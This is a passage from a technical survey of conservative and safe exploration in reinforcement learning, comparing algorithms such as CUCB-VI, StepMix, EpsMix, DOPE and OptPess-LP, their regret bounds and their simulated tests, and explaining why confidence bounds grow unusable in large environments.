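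Suppose an ordinary learner in the plant has regret of at most $2\sqrt t$ and the new recipe is worth 0.72. Then $\Delta_0 = 0.12$ and $\alpha V^{\pi_b} = 0.06$. The deficit can reach at most 5.6, after about 31 exploratory batches. The plant needs 93 batches of the usual recipe to make up for it, and these add about 11 to the regret. After that, the plant never needs the usual recipe again.

Wu and colleagues analysed a cruder plan for bandits, which also has two stages but saves enough to cover the regret of the whole run. Over 10,000 batches, that regret is $2\sqrt{10{,}000} = 200$, and saving enough to cover it takes 3,333 usual batches. Yang and colleagues point out that this is far more than the learner needs, because by the time the regret reaches 200, the learner has long been earning more than the floor in most episodes.

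Their plan requires knowing $\Delta_0$, which nobody knows before learning. The plant could assume that $\Delta_0$ is zero, since the deficit is largest then, but it would need 278 usual batches instead of 93. It would also need a regret bound with explicit constants, and for MDPs these constants can be so large that the first stage never ends. A check before each episode can allow exploration sooner because it uses the data the learner has.

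Their lower bound on the extra regret of any conservative learner comes from the same calculation. Suppose that without a conservative condition, every learner has regret of at least $\xi\sqrt t$ in some environment. After $t = \xi^2/(4(\Delta_0+\alpha V^{\pi_b})^2)$ exploratory episodes in such an environment, the deficit is at least $\xi^2/(4(\Delta_0+\alpha V^{\pi_b}))$. Only baseline episodes can cover it, and each costs $\Delta_0$ in regret. For long enough runs, the total regret is therefore at least of order

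$$\max\left\{\xi\sqrt T,\ \frac{\xi^2\Delta_0}{\alpha V^{\pi_b}\left(\alpha V^{\pi_b}+\Delta_0\right)}\right\},$$

where $T$ is the number of episodes. Earlier lower bounds had needed a specially built family of difficult environments for each type of problem. This argument takes any known lower bound for ordinary learning and converts it.

For tabular MDPs, $\xi^2$ is of order $SAH^3$, while CUCB-VI's bound has $S^2AH^5$ in the same place. Its guarantee is therefore worse than the lower bound by a factor of order $SH^2$, which is 1,200 for 12 states and a horizon of 10. The factor of $S$ comes from requiring the lower bound on a policy's value to hold for every policy the data might suggest, and the factor of $H^2$ comes from looser bounds on how errors add up over an episode. CUCB-VI may do much better in practice than its guarantee.

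Yang and colleagues showed that Budget-Exploration, combined with a variance-based version of UCB-VI, matches the lower bound on regret up to logarithmic factors. When $\Delta_0$ is unknown, they propose LCBCE, which uses a check like CUCB-VI's but recomputes the lower bounds on the values of all past policies in every episode. They report the same regret for it. However, their formula for these bounds in tabular MDPs takes the best action in every state, so it bounds the value of the best policy instead of the candidate's. In the plant, the formula would give the new recipe a bound of 0.6, which is the usual recipe's value, although the new recipe's pessimistic value is 0.52. The printed pseudocode also compares the wrong quantities in its test and, taken literally, would never allow exploration in the plant.

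The first problem is more than an oversight, because a sharp bound is harder to construct for a policy chosen from the data than for the best policy. Li and colleagues construct one for StepMix, and its regret bound is close to the lower bound even though the algorithm meets a stricter condition.

*SaVeR* (2024) adapts the budget argument to a learner that collects data for evaluating a policy while keeping a separate constraint value near the baseline's. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), which studies bandits with an additive limit on the loss relative to a baseline, cautions against carrying such a method's guarantee over to another constraint or type of feedback without checking its assumptions.

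### What happened in the tests

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on two continuing tasks, with narrower intervals than its proof requires, and CUCB-VI on one episodic task.

In the warehouse, monthly demand was uniformly random. Placing an order cost 4 plus 2 per item, storing an item cost 1, and selling one brought in 8. The baseline restocked to four items. Its gain was 0.038 below the best possible, so running it for all 70,000 steps would have led to a regret of about 2,660. The results are averages over 100 runs.

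At first, CUCRL2 had no budget to play anything but the baseline, so its regret grew as fast as the baseline's. It then alternated between the baseline and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It reached this last stage sooner when $\alpha$ was larger, and it met the conservative condition at every $\alpha$ tested.

The second task was to maintain a system with several components that wear out and share the load. It had 121 states and 4 actions. The baseline was a good maintenance rule that took a random action 30% of the time. Its gain was 0.82, compared with the best possible gain of 0.89. With $\alpha = 0.001$, UCRL2 violated the condition 53% of the time up to step 140,000 and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 had no violations but learned more slowly.

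Such a small $\alpha$ allows very few experiments. By step 140,000, the baseline alone would have saved about 115 units of reward, enough for only 140 steps that might earn nothing. But the baseline's random actions gave the learner data about alternatives without using any of this budget. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* relies on the same effect in bandits, where the learner can learn from the baseline's rounds if the baseline picks each arm some of the time. A baseline without random actions, like the plant's usual recipe, would have made this test much harder.

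The episodic test used a three-by-four grid with a goal and a trap, and each episode lasted 10 steps. The rewards were −2 for a move, 10 for the goal and −20 for the trap, and the researchers rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The baseline followed a path around the trap. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the unconstrained learner violated the condition in 83% of the first 300 episodes, a tenth of the run. The paper gives a violation rate only for this learner, not for CUCB-VI. An allowance of 5% of the baseline's value is larger than it sounds, because an ordinary move earns 0.6 after rescaling and even a policy that wanders for ten steps without reaching the goal earns 6.

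### Old lower bounds make the learner too cautious

In the plant, the first trials enter the total at a pessimistic value of 0, and they keep that value even after hundreds of further trials have shown that the recipe is much better. When the recipe is worth 0.62, the recorded values average only 0.47 after about 1,270 trials. The current lower bound is 0.54, and it applies to every batch, including the first.

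If the learner re-evaluates all its past trials with the latest bound, it needs about 430 usual batches instead of 1,470. The deficit peaks after about 320 trials, because from then on each new trial raises the bound for all the earlier ones by enough to offset its own deficit.

This is why Garcelon and colleagues re-evaluated past policies in the warehouse test. Re-evaluation breaks their regret proof at the step that compares the value of the actual next state with the average value over all possible next states. The differences cancel out over time if the learner fixed the values before it saw the next state. But a re-evaluated value depends on data that include that state, so the differences may be biased in one direction.

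It seems the learner can avoid this by keeping the old lower bound for each past episode, computing a new one and using the larger of the two. Both are valid, so the check remains safe. If the check fails with the larger values, it would also have failed with the old ones, so the original argument still limits the number of baseline episodes.

In their paper on bandits, Garcelon and colleagues measured how much loose bounds matter. They compared an ordinary optimistic learner, a conservative learner that used estimated bounds, and a conservative learner that could evaluate the condition exactly. The learner with exact evaluation had almost the same regret as the ordinary one, while the learner with estimated bounds had much more. In that simulation, nearly all the extra regret came from uncertainty about whether the condition held, rather than from the condition itself.

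The learner can count past exploration by the rewards it actually received, minus an allowance for luck. This allowance grows with the square root of the number of trials and doesn't depend on how many unknown quantities the model has. The same reasoning works for episodes, because an episode's total reward equals the policy's value on average. For the plant with 16 production lines, the allowance after 440 episodes is about 0.5 per episode, while separate L1 balls for each line lower the computed value by about 2.2. The learner still needs the model to evaluate the candidate policy, which has no rewards to count yet.

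Garcelon and colleagues also changed what the learner does when the most optimistic action fails the check. It looks for the most optimistic action among those that pass, rather than going straight back to the baseline. Such an action can both add to the budget and provide new data. With many states, a learner has too many policies to check them all, but it could still check a short list.

### Recognising trouble in a run

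The learner may play the baseline for a long stretch for several reasons, and its records usually show which one applies. The useful figures are the budget, the candidate policy's optimistic and pessimistic values, and the total reward received in exploratory episodes.

If no candidate has an optimistic value above the baseline's, the learner has ruled out the alternatives, and running the baseline is the right choice. If a candidate has a higher optimistic value than the baseline but fails the check, dividing the shortfall by $\alpha V^{\pi_b}$ gives the number of baseline episodes to run first. In the plant, the wait is never more than nine episodes. If the wait is longer than the planned run, $\alpha$ is too small or the intervals are too wide for the method to be useful.

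Sometimes the budget doesn't grow even while the baseline is running. In an episodic task with a known baseline, it must rise by exactly $\alpha V^{\pi_b}$ in every baseline episode, so any other change is a programming error. For example, leaving out the factor of $(1-\alpha)$ stops the budget from growing. In continuing tasks, the phases may be too short to make up for their switching charges. If the baseline's value is unknown, using a high estimate on one side of the check and a low estimate on the other can also cancel most of the gain.

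Old pessimistic values cause a large gap between the recorded total for exploratory episodes and the rewards the learner received in them. Re-evaluation should close much of this gap. If it doesn't, the current intervals are too wide, perhaps because the trials are spread over so many state-action pairs that each has only a few visits.

It is more serious if exploratory episodes yield less total reward than their pessimistic values predicted. If the shortfall is too large to be chance, the plausible set probably doesn't contain the true environment, and the learner should return to the baseline policy until someone finds out why.

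## Keeping every single episode above the floor

When every episode must meet the floor, the learner can't use the budget from earlier episodes. The check becomes $\underline V_k \ge \gamma$, so the policy's own pessimistic value has to reach the floor. Because a policy may choose actions at random, Li and colleagues let the learner explore by mixing the baseline with the policy it wants to try, in proportions that keep the average value above the floor.

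In the plant, the untried recipe has a pessimistic value of 0 and the usual recipe is worth 0.6. A policy that picks the new recipe with probability $w$ has a pessimistic value of $0.6(1-w)$, which is at least 0.54 when $w$ is at most 0.1. The plant can therefore start exploring with its first batch. On average it makes one trial for every nine usual batches, the same rate as under the cumulative condition. Once the new recipe's pessimistic value reaches 0.52, $w$ can be 0.75, which again matches the earlier rate. The plant only loses the option of running usual batches first to allow a planned series of trials later.

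This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a policy's value averages over its own random choices. Every batch's expected value meets the floor before the draw, but a batch may still be worthless if the draw selects the new recipe. In a hospital, each patient would have a 10% chance of receiving the untried treatment.

### StepMix

With one decision per episode, the learner only has to choose $w$. In longer episodes, it must also choose where in the episode to explore. Li and colleagues' StepMix makes this choice in each episode when the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not.

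1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all earlier episodes, separately for each step.
2. Compute the optimistic policy.
3. Build $H+1$ candidates. Candidate $h$ follows the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, so candidate $H$ is the baseline and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy.
4. Compute the pessimistic value $\underline V^{(h)}$ of each candidate.
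5. Find the smallest $h$ for which $\underline V^{(h)} \ge \gamma$. This is the boldest candidate that passes.
6. If $h=0$, run the optimistic policy. If no candidate passes, run the baseline. Otherwise, mix candidate $h$ with candidate $h-1$, the next bolder one.

At the start, even the baseline may fail in step 5, because the learner has too little data to confirm its value. The learner runs it anyway, assuming it is safe.

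The weight on the bolder candidate is

$$\rho = \frac{\underline V^{(h)}-\gamma}{\underline V^{(h)}-\underline V^{(h-1)}} .$$

Suppose the plant now chooses the recipe, drying time and packaging for each batch. Each of these three decisions has a new option, and the optimistic policy picks all three new options. The floor is still 0.54.

| Candidate | Recipe | Drying | Packaging | Pessimistic value |
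|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | usual | usual | usual | 0.60 |
| 2 | usual | usual | new | 0.60 |
| 1 | usual | new | new | 0.50 |
| 0 | new | new | new | 0.30 |

Candidate 2 is the boldest that passes, and candidate 1 is the next boldest above it. The weight on candidate 1 is $(0.60-0.54)/(0.60-0.50) = 0.6$. The plant therefore uses the usual recipe and the new packaging for every batch, and the new drying time with probability 0.6. The pessimistic value of this mixture is $0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.54$, which equals the floor.

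Exploration usually begins at the end of the episode, where a mistake affects the fewest later rewards, and moves towards the beginning as data accumulate.

### Why the candidates differ in only one step

The calculation of 0.54 assumes that a mixture's value is the weighted average of the two candidates' values. This is true here because the candidates differ only in the drying time. Both reach the drying step with the same probabilities, and both act the same way afterwards. The mixture therefore behaves like candidate 1 with probability 0.6 and like candidate 2 otherwise:

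$$V^{\pi_k} = \rho\,V^{(h-1)} + (1-\rho)\,V^{(h)} \;\ge\; \rho\,\underline V^{(h-1)} + (1-\rho)\,\underline V^{(h)} = \gamma .$$

Mixing policies that differ in two steps can fail badly. Suppose the new recipe works only with the new drying time, and the usual recipe only with the usual one. A matched batch is worth 0.6 and a mismatched batch is worth 0. If the plant picks the recipe and the drying time by separate fair coin flips, half the batches are mismatched. The average value is then 0.3, which is far below the floor even though both original policies pass the check.

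### Anchor policies and a tighter lower bound

StepMix also needs good pessimistic values. For a policy chosen from the data, the simplest allowance for error grows with the square root of the number of states. Li and colleagues reduce this allowance by comparing each candidate policy with an anchor, a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the data.

Let $V^{(h)}$ now stand for candidate $h$'s list of next-state values and $V^{\star(h)}$ for its anchor's. Multiplying a list by the transition probabilities gives its average over next states. The error in the candidate's average splits into two parts:

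$$(\hat p-p)V^{(h)} = (\hat p-p)V^{\star(h)} + (\hat p-p)\big(V^{(h)}-V^{\star(h)}\big).$$

The first part involves a fixed list, so an ordinary bound for a single average covers it, however many states there are. The second part still needs a bound that holds for every possible list, but it shrinks faster than the first because the two lists become more alike as the learner finds better policies.

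The optimal policy is a suitable anchor for a learner without a floor. But StepMix's early policies are close to the baseline and may be far from the optimal policy, so each candidate needs its own anchor. The anchor for candidate $h$ follows the baseline for $h$ steps and the optimal policy afterwards. These anchors are unknown in advance, but the learner never has to compute them because only the proof uses them.

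The resulting lower bound on the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\underline Q(s,a) = r + \hat p\,\underline V - 3\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(\overline V)\,\beta^{\star}}{n}} - \frac{22H^2\beta}{n} - \frac{2}{H}\,\hat p\,(\overline V-\underline V),$$

and the learner raises any negative result to zero. Here $n$ is the number of visits, and $\overline V$ and $\underline V$ are the upper and lower bounds on the next-state values. Both $\beta^{\star}$ and $\beta$ are logarithmic in the length of the run, but only $\beta$ also grows in proportion to the number of states, and it is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$.

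The anchors also explain why StepMix eventually stops relying on the baseline. Switching to the optimal policy partway through can't make an episode worse on average, so every anchor's value is at least the baseline's. In an episode where the learner runs a mixture or the baseline, the relevant pessimistic value is therefore at least $\kappa$ below the anchors' value, where $\kappa$ is the distance from the baseline's value to the floor. Over $n$ such episodes, these gaps add up to at least $n\kappa$. But more data narrow the gaps, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt n$. This limits $n$ to the order of $1/\kappa^2$ when $\kappa$ is small.

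With the constants in the theorem, this can still take very long. For 5 states, 5 actions, 3 steps, 100,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the term $22H^2\beta/n$ alone is about $16{,}400/n$. If visits were spread evenly, each state-action pair would have 4,000 visits at each of the later steps, and the term would still be 4.1. No policy can earn more than 3 in an episode, so the lower bound would be zero. A learner needs smaller constants than the proof provides if it is to explore within such a run.

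### Drawing one policy for the whole episode

Li and colleagues' second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses between the optimistic policy and the baseline, with no intermediate candidates. It runs the optimistic policy if that policy passes the check. If it fails and even the baseline's pessimistic value is too low, EpsMix runs the baseline. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random before the episode starts and runs it for the whole episode, with probabilities that bring the average pessimistic value to the floor.

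In the three-decision plant, the pessimistic value is 0.30 for the optimistic policy and 0.60 for the baseline. EpsMix therefore runs the optimistic policy with probability $(0.60-0.54)/(0.60-0.30) = 0.2$. The random draw can't mismatch recipe and drying time, because both choices come from the same policy. But on average one batch in five follows the optimistic policy, which may be worth only 0.30.

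Li and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix is less conservative than StepMix, since the policy it selects may be below the floor and only the average over the draw is safe. The two differ partly in when they make the draw. StepMix draws during the episode, and if it selects the new drying time, that batch may then be worth only 0.50. The effect is milder here with StepMix because its draw changes one decision instead of three. When an episode has only one decision, the two algorithms do the same thing.

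### Limits on a separate cost

Two earlier algorithms handle a more general problem, in which every episode must keep a separate expected cost below a limit $\tau$. Both need a baseline with a known cost $c_0$ below that limit. The best policy under such a limit may have to randomise, and backward induction can't find it, so the algorithms solve a linear programme whose variables describe how often the policy takes each action in each state at each step.

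Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) introduced OptPess-LP in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. The learner plans with the estimated transition probabilities, raises the cost of every action to allow for error and adds a bonus to every reward. If the baseline's raised cost is at least $(\tau+c_0)/2$, the learner runs the baseline. Otherwise it runs the policy with the highest reward, including the bonus, among those whose raised cost is at most $\tau$. The best policy may fail this cost test. The bonus must therefore be large enough that some policy that passes, such as a mixture of the best policy and the baseline, has a reward, including the bonus, at least as high as the best policy's true reward.

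*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) adds a second source of optimism. Its algorithm, also called DOPE, first runs the baseline for a preset number of episodes. It then chooses a policy together with the plausible transition probabilities that suit it best, while still using raised costs. The learner therefore tests the cost limit in a favourable environment, but the extra cost is large enough to cover the difference between any plausible environment and the true one, so the true cost also stays below the limit.

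Neither algorithm works without a known safe policy. Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual for when none is known. It requires only the cost $c_0$ of some safe policy, not the policy itself. It exceeds the limit in early episodes but keeps the total excess below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. This guarantee is cumulative, so episodes below the limit can offset those above it.

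### What the stricter guarantee costs

To compare the three methods, Li and colleagues turn the floor into a cost limit. The cost of an action is one minus its reward, and the limit is $H-\gamma$. The table omits logarithms and constant factors. For the first two algorithms, it also omits terms that don't grow with the number of episodes $K$.

| Algorithm | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{H^6S^3AK}$ |
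| DOPE | $\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{H^6S^2AK}$ |
| StepMix and EpsMix | $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3SA\left(\frac{\Delta_0}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S\Delta_0}{\kappa}+S\right)$ |

In the last row, $\kappa$ affects only terms that don't grow with $K$. With 4 states, 3 steps and $\kappa = 0.5$, the part of DOPE's bound that grows with $K$ is about 21 times StepMix's, and OptPess-LP's is about 42 times StepMix's. These are upper bounds, and part of the difference is because DOPE and OptPess-LP solve a harder problem.

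Li and colleagues say that StepMix's additional regret matches the lower bound for the cumulative condition up to a constant. The part of that regret with $1/\kappa^2$ is $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$ times the lower bound. This factor is 3 in the plant, but it grows without limit as the permitted loss shrinks, so the match is close only when $\kappa$ isn't much smaller than $\Delta_0$.

### Small tests

Li and colleagues first tested their algorithms on random environments with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps, averaging over 10 runs. StepMix and EpsMix never violated the floor, and both converged to the best policy, with EpsMix converging slightly faster. A standard optimistic learner also converged but violated the floor in early episodes. A higher floor slowed both conservative algorithms, and a better baseline helped them.

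The baseline made this test easier than many real problems. Like the baseline in the maintenance test, it chose every action some of the time and so supplied data about the alternatives. It also favoured actions with higher true long-term values.

The second test had 4 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, and included DOPE and OptPess-LP. None of the four algorithms violated the floor. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, which suggests that it explored less efficiently. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, so its regret grew linearly throughout the run.

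OptPess-LP's wide allowances can explain this. It adds $(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/N}$ to each action's cost, where $N$ is the number of visits and $Z$ is a logarithm. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a run of a million episodes, the learner would have to run the baseline for roughly 590,000 episodes before its rule allowed anything else, even if the baseline always visited the same three state-action pairs.

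Bura and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in their own tests, which ran each algorithm with its original intervals in two environments. One had three states in a circle. In the other, a wireless station filled a video buffer and could use its fast service for at most half of the 10 steps on average. Over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the cost limit, while an optimistic algorithm without cautious costs did. OptPess-LP stayed with the baseline for long stretches.

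Bura and colleagues attribute DOPE's advantage to its optimism about the transitions, but its confidence intervals may explain part of it. Every move in the three-state environment is deterministic, so DOPE's Bernstein intervals for the transitions shrink in proportion to $1/n$, while OptPess-LP's shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

### Limiting the losses within an episode

Xu and colleagues limit the losses that build up within an episode to $\eta$, and their algorithm enforces this limit by overriding the optimistic policy. At each step, the learner estimates how much the chosen action may lose compared with the current baseline. The estimate is an upper bound on the baseline's value in that state minus a lower bound on the value of taking the action and then returning to the baseline. The learner adds up these estimates, follows the optimistic policy while the sum is at most $\eta/2$,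 and then follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. Stopping at half the limit leaves room for the last exploratory action, which by assumption loses at most $\eta/2$.

This rule permits one exploratory action even when the learner has no data about it, because the sum starts at zero. The safety of that action depends entirely on the assumption. In the plant, where a new batch might lose the full 0.6, the assumption holds for an untried recipe only if $\eta$ is at least 1.2.

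The override may also prevent the learner from ever exploring states that occur late in an episode, if it always explores at the start and then returns to the baseline. Xu and colleagues therefore spread one optimistic episode over several real ones. The learner stores the state in which it stopped exploring. In the next episode it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then continues with the optimistic policy. When it has collected $H$ optimistic steps, it joins them into one record and updates the optimistic policy.

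To ensure that the learner finds the remembered state again, Xu and colleagues assume that every policy gets from any state to any other in at most $H/2$ steps on average. This is very restrictive because it allows at most $H/2+1$ states, or 11 when $H = 20$. Every policy must return to each state within $H/2+1$ steps on average, and it can be in only one state at a time. They use the assumption to bound regret, but not to prove safety.

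The first medical simulation, of sepsis treatment, had 750 states. Earlier researchers had built it from hospital records, grouping patients by condition. The 25 actions combined five doses of intravenous fluid with five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, and the reward depended on whether the patient survived. Each algorithm started with 500 random past episodes and then ran for 50,000 episodes of 20 steps, with limits $\eta$ between 0.078 and 0.119.

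The regret of Xu and colleagues' algorithm levelled off about as fast as that of an ordinary optimistic learner and of CUCB-VI. Their algorithm met the limit most of the time, while the other two violated it much more often. CUCB-VI's violations are expected, because it aims only at the cumulative condition. But meeting the limit most of the time is weaker than the theorem's guarantee that, with high probability, no episode exceeds the limit.

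The simulation probably didn't satisfy all the conditions of the proof. The proof's allowance for each state-action pair is $4H\sqrt{SL/N}$, where $L$ is a logarithm. Even if all million steps of the run had visited a single pair, its allowance with $\delta = 0.05$ would be about 12, which is over a hundred times the limit. A version that learned anything useful must have used much smaller allowances.

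The second simulation modeled HIV treatment with six continuous measurements and four drug combinations. Each episode covered 1,000 days, with a decision every five days. Xu and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and treated nearby states as the same when looking for the remembered state. They trained on 10,000 random samples and then ran 1,000 episodes.

With limits of 40, 60 and 100, the highest returns were 3.84, 3.72 and 3.78 million. A learner that always followed the cautious baseline reached 3.75 million, and Q-learning, a standard model-free method, reached 3.82 million. The reported errors were between 0.03 and 0.09 million, so the test shows little difference in returns. Overriding had a clearer effect on violations, greatly reducing them compared with Q-learning. The theory doesn't cover this version.

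### Learning the baseline from records

All these methods need a safe baseline policy to fall back on, but an organisation may have only records of what its staff did. Li and colleagues show how to extract a baseline from such records when the staff's unknown policy $\mu$ was above the floor. They run backward induction on the recorded frequencies, subtract an allowance for error from every estimate and choose the action with the highest remaining value. StepMix then uses the resulting policy as its baseline.

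The number of recorded episodes must be at least

$$n = \frac{16\,c^2\,\iota^2\,H^5SA}{(V^{\mu}-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \iota = \ln\frac{2HSA}{\delta},$$

where $c$ is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the extracted policy is then worth at least the midpoint between the staff's value and the floor. StepMix uses the other half of $\delta$ for its own learning. The guarantee thus survives, but the learner may have only half the original margin for exploration. Halving $\kappa$ multiplies the term with $1/\kappa^2$ in the regret bound by four.

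The number of episodes required is largest when the staff barely exceed the floor, since halving their margin quadruples it. Doubling the episode length $H$ has a larger effect, multiplying the number by more than 32.

Li and colleagues tested this with 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes in the environment with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps. The floor was 2.2, so the staff's margin could be at most 0.8. With $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's formula gives almost 10 million episodes as a sufficient number, but far fewer were enough for a usable baseline in this small environment. Learning the baseline from records had little effect on performance, and more records gave the learner a better starting point.

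## Why the method fails in large environments

The MDP methods so far keep a separate estimate for every state-action pair, except for a neural network version of Xu and colleagues' algorithm, which has no guarantee. Daoudi and colleagues abandon this approach in larger problems because, they write, building a provably good model is "possible only in restricted cases, for example in tabular MDPs or linear mixture MDPs".

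They don't prove this, and their two cases are only examples. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) analyses another, low-rank MDPs, whose transitions depend on a small number of features that the learner has to discover. The word "provably" also matters, because a learned model can be useful without any proof. In *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026), a robot planner previews its plans with a learned video model, and it outperformed leading alternatives on new tasks in simulation and on real robots. But a safety check needs a bound on the error in the model's forecast, and in large environments that bound is usually missing or too wide to use.

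### The data needed for each pair

Weissman's inequality shows how the cost grows. With $m$ possible next states and a failure probability of $q$, an L1 ball of radius $r$ needs

$$n = \frac{2}{r^2}\ln\frac{2^m-2}{q} \;\approx\; \frac{2}{r^2}\left(m\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{q}\right)$$

visits. With a radius of 0.2, the error in the average of any next-state values between 0 and 1 is at most 0.1. The table shows how many visits this accuracy takes when $q$ is 0.001, and the total for an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, which has 10,000 pairs. In the first row the learner needs the average of only one list of values, fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough.

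| What the bound has to cover | Visits per pair | Transitions for 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One list of values, any number of next states | 380 | 3.8 million |
| Every list of values, 3 next states | 440 | 4.4 million |
| Every list of values, 100 next states | 3,800 | 38 million |
| Every list of values, 1,000 next states | 35,000 | 350 million |

At one transition per second, 350 million transitions take 11 years. A conservative learner would need longer, because it can't ensure that it visits all pairs equally often.

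Requiring high confidence adds little to the number of samples needed. With 1,000 next states, $m \ln 2$ is 693 and $\ln(1/q)$ is only 7. The first term is large because the guarantee must cover every list of values, and so every policy the data might suggest. A policy fixed in advance is much easier to evaluate. Chen and colleagues show that, for a given horizon and accuracy, this can take $S$ times fewer samples than learning the policy's transition probabilities. Even a poor estimate of the model can give a good estimate of that one policy's value.

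Research on reward-free exploration also measures how much experience a learner needs to explore an environment. The learner explores without seeing any rewards and must then find a good policy for whatever reward function it receives. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gave the first nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the experience needed. Its algorithm takes each state and step in turn and finds policies that reach that state at that step, treating arrival as the only reward. It then runs policies chosen at random from these and estimates the transition probabilities from the results. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, since they hardly affect any policy's value.

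This learner needs on the order of $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best when $\varepsilon$ is small, ignoring logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$. For a single reward function known from the start, the order is $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$, so covering all reward functions increases the required number of episodes by a factor of $S$.

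*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raised the lower bound to $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for environments whose transitions may differ from step to step. No algorithm can therefore remove the extra factor of $S$, and an earlier algorithm already matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. If the reward function comes from a small known set, $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a lower bound of order $(SA/\varepsilon^2)(\ln(1/\delta)+S)$ for rewards on a different scale. In that bound, $S$ is added to the confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)$, just as $m\ln 2$ is in Weissman's formula.

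These lower bounds don't apply directly to conservative exploration, where the reward function stays the same. But the learner still has to evaluate whichever policy it chooses from the data. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, there are $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic policies. StepMix needs a smaller allowance to cover them all, but part of that allowance is still proportional to $S/n$, so the number of visits it needs per state-action pair also grows with the number of states.

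Known limits on which states can come next, like those in the warehouse, can reduce the number of visits needed much further. If each action has only three possible next states, 440 visits per state-action pair are enough, however many states the environment has. The learner has to make those visits to every pair, so the total still grows with the number of pairs.

### No transfer between states

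In a tabular model, visits to one state-action pair provide no information about any other. With 1,000 possible next states, the L1 ball excludes no transition distribution until a pair has about 350 visits. Until then, the worst-case model can be one in which the action always leads to the worst state.

In a continuous environment, the same state almost never occurs twice. The learner can divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one state, but the number of cells grows quickly. In Xu and colleagues' HIV simulation, splitting each of the six measurements into 10 ranges gives a million cells and, with four drug combinations, four million cell-action pairs. The test used about 210,000 steps of data, or one visit for every 19 pairs. Patients in the same cell also differ, so the intervals must be wide enough to cover those differences. Halving each range's width makes the patients in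 a cell more alike but multiplies the number of cells by 64.

Even rare gaps in the data can lower the pessimistic value a great deal. Suppose a policy earns 1 at each of 100 steps, so its true value is 100. Each step has a 1% chance of requiring an action the learner has never tried in that state, but the learner knows everything else about the policy. In the worst case, the policy earns nothing from the first such step on, so its pessimistic value is about 63.

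The learner could apply what it learns in one state to nearby states if it were given a limit on how much the transition probabilities change between them. But data can't confirm such a limit for states the learner has never visited, so someone has to supply it. Linear mixture MDPs rely on a different assumption, under which every visit helps estimate the same few weights. The learner can then transfer information between state-action pairs and doesn't need many visits to each one.

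### Errors add up over an episode

Suppose the learner does have a good model, whose transition probabilities are within an L1 distance $e$ of the true ones for every pair. The rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Let $V_h$ be a policy's true value from step $h$ onwards and $\hat V_h$ its value in the model. The error in the average over next states splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{s'} p\,V_{h+1} - \sum_{s'} \hat p\,\hat V_{h+1} = \sum_{s'} (p-\hat p)\,V_{h+1} + \sum_{s'} \hat p\,\big(V_{h+1}-\hat V_{h+1}\big).$$

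After step $h$, there are $H-h$ steps left, so $V_{h+1}$ lies between 0 and $H-h$. The first part is therefore at most $(e/2)(H-h)$. The second part is at most the largest error at the next step. Working back from the end of the episode, where the error is zero, gives

$$\big|V_1-\hat V_1\big| \;\le\; \frac{e}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h) \;=\; \frac{H(H-1)\,e}{4}.$$

With 100 steps and $e = 0.01$, the bound is about 25 out of a maximum reward of 100, even though the model misplaces at most half a percentage point of probability at each step.

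This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about imperfect models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it exaggerates large errors, because over many steps it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-e/2)^t$, which leads to the bound

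$$H-\frac{2}{e}\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{e}{2}\Big)^{H}\right).$$

In the example this is about 21 instead of 25, and 21 is the best possible figure without further assumptions. A policy may earn 1 at every step in the true environment, while in the model it has an $e/2$ chance at each step of entering a state where it never earns anything again.

With the plant's radius of 0.2, the improved bound for 100 steps is 90 out of 100. Reducing the radius to 0.01 takes about 174,000 visits to each state-action pair if there are three possible next states, and 14 million if there are 1,000.

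Errors matter less in environments where a policy recovers quickly from bad luck. If the policy's values in different states differ by no more than 1 at each step, a model with $e = 0.01$ is wrong by at most 0.5 over the 100 steps. A shop that can restock within a day is closer to this case than a robot that can fall and break.

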